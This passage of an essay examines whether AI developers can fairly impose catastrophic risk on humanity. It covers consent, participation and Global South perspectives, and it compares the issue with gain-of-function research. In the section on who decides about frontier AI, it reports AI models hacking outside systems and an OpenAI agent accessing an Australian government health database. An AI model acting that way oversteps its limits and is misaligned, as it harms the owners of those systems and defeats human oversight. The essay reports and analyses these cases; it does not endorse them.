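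Risking present lives to make future people richer could still be unfair. If the economy grows by 2% a year without advanced AI, people a century from now will already be about seven times richer than people today, so the poorer group would be taking risks for the richer one. A farmer in Malawi could object to that just as strongly as to taking the risk for today's shareholders.

Future generations do not clearly gain from haste either. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if we count everyone who might ever live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A developer who appeals to future people should therefore be exceptionally careful, since extinction would prevent those people from ever existing. Philosophers disagree about whether never existing harms anyone, but if it does not, it is also hard to say that future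 people have a claim on us to hurry.

The time-based argument works fully in one case, where AI systems outlive humanity and have lives worth living. There would then be real beneficiaries, the AI systems, as well as real human victims. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should not fear or resist succession by AI, though he doesn't propose killing anyone. Nobody knows whether AI systems could have good lives, so this is a very speculative reason to call the present world a sacrifice zone.

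### Peoples whose worlds have already ended

Indigenous scholars object to a different part of species-wide talk, the assumption that the catastrophe lies ahead. *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, by the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, is about climate change, not AI. Like McLaughlin, Whyte observes that Indigenous peoples have already suffered much of what others dread, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures under colonialism. In the 19th century the United States moved Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, so they had to adapt to a different climate within a few years. Whyte reports that for people who lose access to a plant or animal in this way, the effect is comparable to its extinction.

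Whyte suggests that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have seen as a dystopia. He quotes Larry Gross, who writes that Native Americans "have seen the end of their respective worlds" and survived the apocalypse. A story in which humanity moves from stability into crisis for the first time leaves out their history.

A world that ends and leaves descendants, though, is a catastrophe with survivors. Whyte doesn't claim, and his argument doesn't show, that extinction would be nothing new. The argument is better evidence about who tends to be harmed when a powerful society takes up something it regards as progress. It also corrects a common way of ranking disasters, which treats anything short of extinction as a setback that humanity gets over. Many peoples of the Americas never recovered from the conquest, which killed tens of millions of people, even though humanity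 as a whole did.

Singh and Vale make a similar case about AI itself in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. They argue that AI already creates hazards in poorer countries that match the predicted risks from superintelligence in size and moral importance. Their examples are partly autonomous weapons that richer states use in the Middle East and Africa, call-centre jobs moving to chatbots, and mining and electronic waste. They describe asteroids and runaway machines as only the "one-hit knock-outs" among existential risks, and argue that many smaller pressures can also make a society fall apart if it is vulnerable enough.

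They are right that vulnerability can turn an ordinary shock into a ruinous one, but they don't show that the harms are equal in size. Losing a call-centre job can be a disaster for a family in Manila without threatening the existence of the Philippines. The industry there grew by several hundred thousand jobs between 2020 and 2024, despite a forecast in the essay that chatbots would handle about a third of the work by the end of 2021. More capable AI may still cause the job losses they worry about.

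Singh and Vale have a stronger point about what counts as success. Bostrom's own list of existential risks includes "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches an advanced stage of technology but ends up in a permanently dismal state. Singh and Vale argue that this should cover a future where people avoid a hostile superintelligence but much of the Global South is left in misery. If that misery were permanent, it would fit Bostrom's definition. Such a catastrophe would also leave survivors, so its effects on different groups could be compared.

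### When to speak of all humanity

Critics of species-wide language think it protects the powerful. Political Theology Network's *Enemies of Humanity* argues that talk of "human impacts" on the climate hides who is most vulnerable, and calls humanity a "power-laundering concept". Promise Institute's *Ecological Crisis, Climate Justice and Racial Justice* (2023) summarises a UN report in which Tendayi Achiume treats the global ecological crisis as a racial justice crisis and finds marginalised groups concentrated in "racial sacrifice zones". In Institute for Social Concerns' *Transforming sacrifice zones into sacred zones* (2026), Juskus warns that people who look only at the "hole in the sky" may overlook the holes in the ground.

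The criticism applies to some claims about humanity and AI but not others. "AI could kill all of humanity" is accurate, and naming a smaller group would be misleading. "Humanity is gambling with AI" is false for the reason Malm and Hornborg gave about warming. "Humanity will benefit from AI" may turn out to be true only on average. "Humanity would survive" is the most misleading of these claims if it describes a pandemic that kills a billion people, most of them poor.

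## Consent and participation when everyone is exposed

If only a few companies are taking a catastrophic risk with AI, everyone else can object that they weren't consulted, even if the risk is spread evenly. Suppose ten climbers share a rope, and the two in front decide to cross a snow bridge without asking the others. If the bridge breaks, all ten will fall. The other eight can still object that they had no say, even though the leaders face the same danger. Standards about who takes part in a decision therefore apply to extinction risk more easily than standards about how risk is distributed.

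### What a fair procedure requires

The least demanding standard is meaningful involvement. The US Environmental Protection Agency long defined it by four conditions: people can take part in decisions that may affect their health or environment, their contributions can influence those decisions, officials consider their concerns, and officials seek out the people affected. For a landfill, this means holding a hearing near the site before the agency decides. The agency may still approve the landfill over everyone's objections.

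Free, prior and informed consent is a stricter standard than participation. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) requires it for storing hazardous materials on Indigenous land, among other things. Consent is free if nobody threatens or bribes the community, prior if it comes before the project is approved, and informed if people understand the dangers. Governments still dispute whether a community's refusal is always final, and the declaration is not a binding treaty.

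In *Environmental Justice* (2002), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette proposes a principle of prima facie political equality, which covers both the sharing of burdens and participation in decisions. "Prima facie" means that equal treatment is the default and anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so. If a community had no say in a siting decision, the company or agency has to show why that was acceptable, and the community doesn't have to prove it was unfair.

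One of her cases is a uranium enrichment plant planned for Louisiana around 1990. Leaders in the town of Homer, about five miles from the eventual site, agreed to the plant and helped choose the site, but people in Forest Grove and Center Springs, the two Black communities next to it, had no part in the decision. As the company narrowed its list, the average Black share of the population within a mile rose from 28% across 78 sites to 65% across the last six, and 97% at the chosen site. A federal licensing board refused the licence in 1997, and the company gave up the following year.

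### Who decides about frontier AI

Boards and executives of AI companies make most of the decisions. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group based in Kenya, pointed out in the Brookings webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) that frontier developers usually decide alone which parts of a model to release, and sometimes who gets access. Managers can ignore employees' warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

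Investors come closer to informed consent than the public does. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor can respond to that warning by declining to invest, but neither she nor anyone else can opt out of the risk to their lives.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Congress did not vote on it and no other government signed it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Greg Brockman, one of the executives at the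 White House that day, had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, which is a way of getting attention that few people affected by AI can afford.

Dario Amodei signed the Accord for Anthropic but called it only "a start". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Although it is fair to be wary of rules drafted by the head of a frontier developer, Congress would have to pass them, so Americans would have more say than they had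 over the Accord. People in other countries would have no vote on the law, though it might protect them too.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, had much wider participation. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. A report from the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies and human rights groups, counts over 100 countries and 2,200 participants. It also says a co-chair acknowledged criticism that the meeting could not accommodate every member state. Campaign groups needed accreditation, and nobody could attend purely as a private individual, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Dialogue has no power to stop a company from training a model, and its purpose, according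 to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is to share experience and build common approaches.

| Decision-maker or forum | Who had a voice | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Company boards | Directors, executives and large shareholders; employees informally | The board, or a shareholder with enough votes |
| White House Accord | The president, his advisers and six companies | Each company, because signing was voluntary |
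| Amodei's proposed law | American politicians and the people who can vote for or lobby them | Congress now; the US government if the law passed |
| Global Dialogue in Geneva | Governments and accredited organisations | Nobody |

Neither Geneva nor the White House fully met the Environmental Protection Agency's definition. Many of the right people took part in Geneva, but they had no decision to influence, and very few of the people the White House decision would affect were included in making it.

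Under Shrader-Frechette's principle, the people who made these decisions have to justify leaving others out. Expertise is a good reason to let engineers design the safety tests, but not to exclude others from deciding how much danger the benefits are worth. People can make that judgment without technical training, just as a passenger can decide whether to board a plane without knowing how to fly it.

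They could also argue that they have no time to consult anyone because their rivals won't wait. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, agrees that it is too late to call for a halt. But *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes a speech in which he still wanted every state, including those without advanced models, to have a meaningful stake in the rules. Urgency is also a weaker excuse when the companies citing it are the ones setting the pace.

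### Voices missing from AI safety

Other countries already have to deal with the results of these companies' decisions. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. The same day, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, where the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

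Many governments want more than dialogue. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly that month, up from five speeches four years earlier. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a technology affecting every state "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) includes similar demands from South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo, both of which linked AI to the minerals they supply.

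Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa thinks the exclusion begins earlier, with who defines safety. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), she separates model risks, such as deception or help with a biological weapon, from deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use a system. Her examples include machines that translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still make that mistake in a clinic. In Geneva, a delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister added that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

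Orembo's argument is strongest for ordinary harms. Testers in Nairobi have no special way to measure the chance of extinction, but they might find faults that testers in London missed, and their government would have its own evidence to bring to negotiations. Orembo suggests a regional institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford to build one alone.

No such institute existed in September 2025, when Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* reported that only 26.8% of the states in one assessment showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Okolo's *A new writing series* (2025) introduces essays from the Global Majority, a term for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Oceania and most of Asia. She objects that the safety debate has focused on speculative existential risks and played down present harms.

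Some researchers from these regions also worry about catastrophe. Chege's definition of AI safety centres on preventing harm from frontier systems. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI used an AI agent without safeguards to design toxic substances, and concluded that people were not taking the danger seriously enough. So African participants would not necessarily move the agenda away from catastrophic risk.

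### How much influence India and Singapore have

*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that poorer countries can do more than watch. India and Singapore (which the paper counts as part of the Global South despite its wealth) could host data centres where developers train dangerous models, and both have programmers who can modify openly released models. Many of the workers who rate AI answers during training also live in the Global South. Governments there could attach safety conditions to all of this work.

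Abungu and her co-authors also draw on past negotiations. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India headed a push for rich countries to take the lead in cutting emissions, and the final agreement reflects that demand. In 2001, developing countries won confirmation at the World Trade Organization that governments could license cheaper copies of patented medicines to protect public health.

These examples show that poorer countries can shape international rules, but those countries have less leverage over AI. India could refuse to close its own coal plants and South Africa could license medicines for its own patients, but neither country can block a training run in Texas. A developer that dislikes India's conditions can probably find a data centre elsewhere, and it will need fewer human raters if AI systems can do the rating.

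Smaller countries have had more success putting proposals forward. Balakrishnan suggested a UN framework convention on AI. Finland and Norway led more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models. At a follow-up meeting in October, Singapore's prime minister proposed an international scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

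Wide agreement has so far produced weak commitments. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Even if India or Singapore won real influence, Malawi would still depend on how they used it.

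### What people say when pollsters ask

Surveys give some idea of what people might say if consulted. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with KPMG, covers 47. A September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, covered only Americans but came closer to addressing the question of speed.

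| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 5,023 in the United States | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? | Median country: 34% more concerned, 16% more excited, 42% both |
| Gillespie and colleagues | 48,340 people in 47 countries | Are you willing to trust AI systems? | Yes: 57% in emerging economies, 39% in advanced ones |
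| Reuters/Ipsos | Adults across the United States | Do you worry that AI companies have not done enough to prevent serious harm to society? | 73% worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | The same adults | Would it be good to slow AI development? | 55% said yes |

The survey questions are paraphrased here. Attitudes toward AI don't simply follow a country's income. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Concerned respondents may have been thinking of jobs or fake videos, and excitement about AI in daily life doesn't show that someone would accept a 5% chance of extinction.

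Even a perfect survey would not amount to consent, because people who answer a pollster have not authorised anything, and a company that learned that 55% of Americans wanted it to slow down could still carry on. But a developer can't claim that the public tacitly agrees when most of the people surveyed would prefer it to slow down.

### If everyone could refuse

The main objection to requiring consent is that it would forbid almost everything. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff set out this problem in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012). A right to refuse every risk that other people create would rule out ordinary driving, since any driver might hit a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. This gets worse as the population grows. If only one person in a million objected to an AI system, 8,000 people could each stop it for all eight billion.

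Refusing consent to AI development can also lead to deaths, as Bostrom's case for speed suggests, and patients who die waiting for a cure never agreed to the delay. If everyone could veto building AI but nobody could veto stopping it, the rule would favour the status quo, which is much better for some people than for others.

Hansson argued in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006) that a doctor can ask one patient to consent to one operation, but nobody can list in advance everyone whom a factory or a new technology might harm. He also thought that medical consent gives people too little influence, because they can usually only accept or reject options that experts have already chosen, rather than help to write the plan.

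Siting rules rarely give each person a veto, and there are good reasons not to. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, governments should seek consent from Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions. In Finland, a municipality can refuse a nuclear facility. In January 2000, the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a repository for spent nuclear fuel, and the decision bound the seven who had voted against it. Even a state's refusal may not be final. When Nevada's governor vetoed a similar repository at Yucca Mountain in 2002, Congress overrode him.

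A consent requirement could also be limited to the most dangerous decisions. People make billions of car journeys a day, while a few companies train a small number of frontier models each year. Requiring consent for those training runs would leave driving and nearly all uses of AI unaffected.

Majority approval is easier to accept, though, when people who are outvoted can leave. A resident of Eurajoki who feared the repository could move to another town, with some difficulty, but nobody could move away from a risk of human extinction. If 60% of the world's people approved a dangerous system, 3.2 billion would be exposed without having agreed. This is a reason to require more than a bare majority for extinction risk, and perhaps to keep a limit that no vote can lift.

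### Nobody speaks for humanity

No body can accept or refuse a risk for the whole world as Eurajoki's existing council could for its municipality. In the UN General Assembly, India and Tuvalu have one vote each, although India has more than 100,000 times as many people. States with less than a tenth of the world's population could form a two-thirds majority. Many delegates also represent governments that nobody freely elected, and most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto them.

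Another option is to choose people by lottery, which avoids relying on governments. In 2021, the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change recruited 100 people from around the world this way. Such a group could advise on AI and, unlike survey respondents, its members could take time to learn about the subject. But they couldn't consent on behalf of the world's eight billion people, who never appointed them.

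Nobody can at present obtain humanity's consent to a risk of extinction. Under a strict reading of the consent standard, developers therefore may not impose the risk at all. A more lenient reading requires only meaningful involvement, which is achievable now. For example, governments outside the United States could get test results before a release and a formal chance to object, and the developer or its regulator would have to answer their objections.

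### A fair say might mean faster AI

Wider participation might make AI less safe, though its supporters often expect the opposite. At the General Assembly, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate preemptively. The possible gains from AI help explain these positions. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026) reports the World Bank's view that AI could give developing countries a century's progress in a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates a far smaller gain for sub-Saharan Africa, about 4% of extra output over ten years.

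In 2023, Abungu and her co-authors warned that countries convinced that highly capable AI is crucial to their development might back looser international rules, and they recommended briefing officials on the risks. The briefings are reasonable as long as they are also honest about the benefits. Poorer countries would not be participating in the decision if they were invited only on the condition that they vote for caution.

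People can also want AI's benefits while wanting the most dangerous work to slow down. A clinic in Lagos might gain more from reliable electricity and a cheap model that works in Yoruba than from a more powerful model next year. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". That position supports slower frontier development with wider access to existing systems.

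If a fair process chose rapid AI development, that would answer the procedural complaint but would not remove the danger. People who opposed the decision could still object that the risk was too high for anyone to impose, however the decision was made.

### Laboratories that put the whole world at risk

Research on dangerous pathogens raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2011, scientists in Rotterdam, with American funding, altered an H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The work might help people prepare for a pandemic, but if the virus escaped, it could start one and kill people who had never heard of the laboratory.

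Michael Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health, proposes eight principles for judging gain-of-function experiments. They include keeping risks proportionate to benefits, sharing both fairly, making decisions democratically and consulting internationally. He considers an experiment more acceptable the better it satisfies these principles, so no single person can block a project. The drawback is that large expected benefits could make up for having consulted nobody abroad.

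American rules give the public a small role. Institutions that follow the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community, though a virus that could cause a pandemic endangers people everywhere. A stricter federal policy on pandemic pathogens was due to take effect in May 2025, but a day earlier Trump ordered a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in the meantime. The deadline passed without a new policy. Because these controls work mainly through federal money, they constrain privately funded laboratories much less. Frontier AI developers also rely mostly on private money, so the power to block training that Amodei proposes would go further than the pathogen rules do.

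In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel heard from scientists on both sides, and early in 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards. The panel could have recommended a ban but did not, which is some evidence against the fear that public participation would paralyze risky research.

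The people of Cambridge could speak only for their own city. Indonesia, where H5N1 had killed more people than in any other country, had no panel like Cambridge's to vet the Rotterdam experiment, although the scientists had started from an Indonesian strain. Indonesia had achieved more on vaccines by withholding virus samples that other countries needed. It stopped sharing them around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company was making a vaccine from one of them. In 2011 the World Health Organization's members agreed on a system under which manufacturers that use shared samples give something back, such as vaccines for poorer countries.
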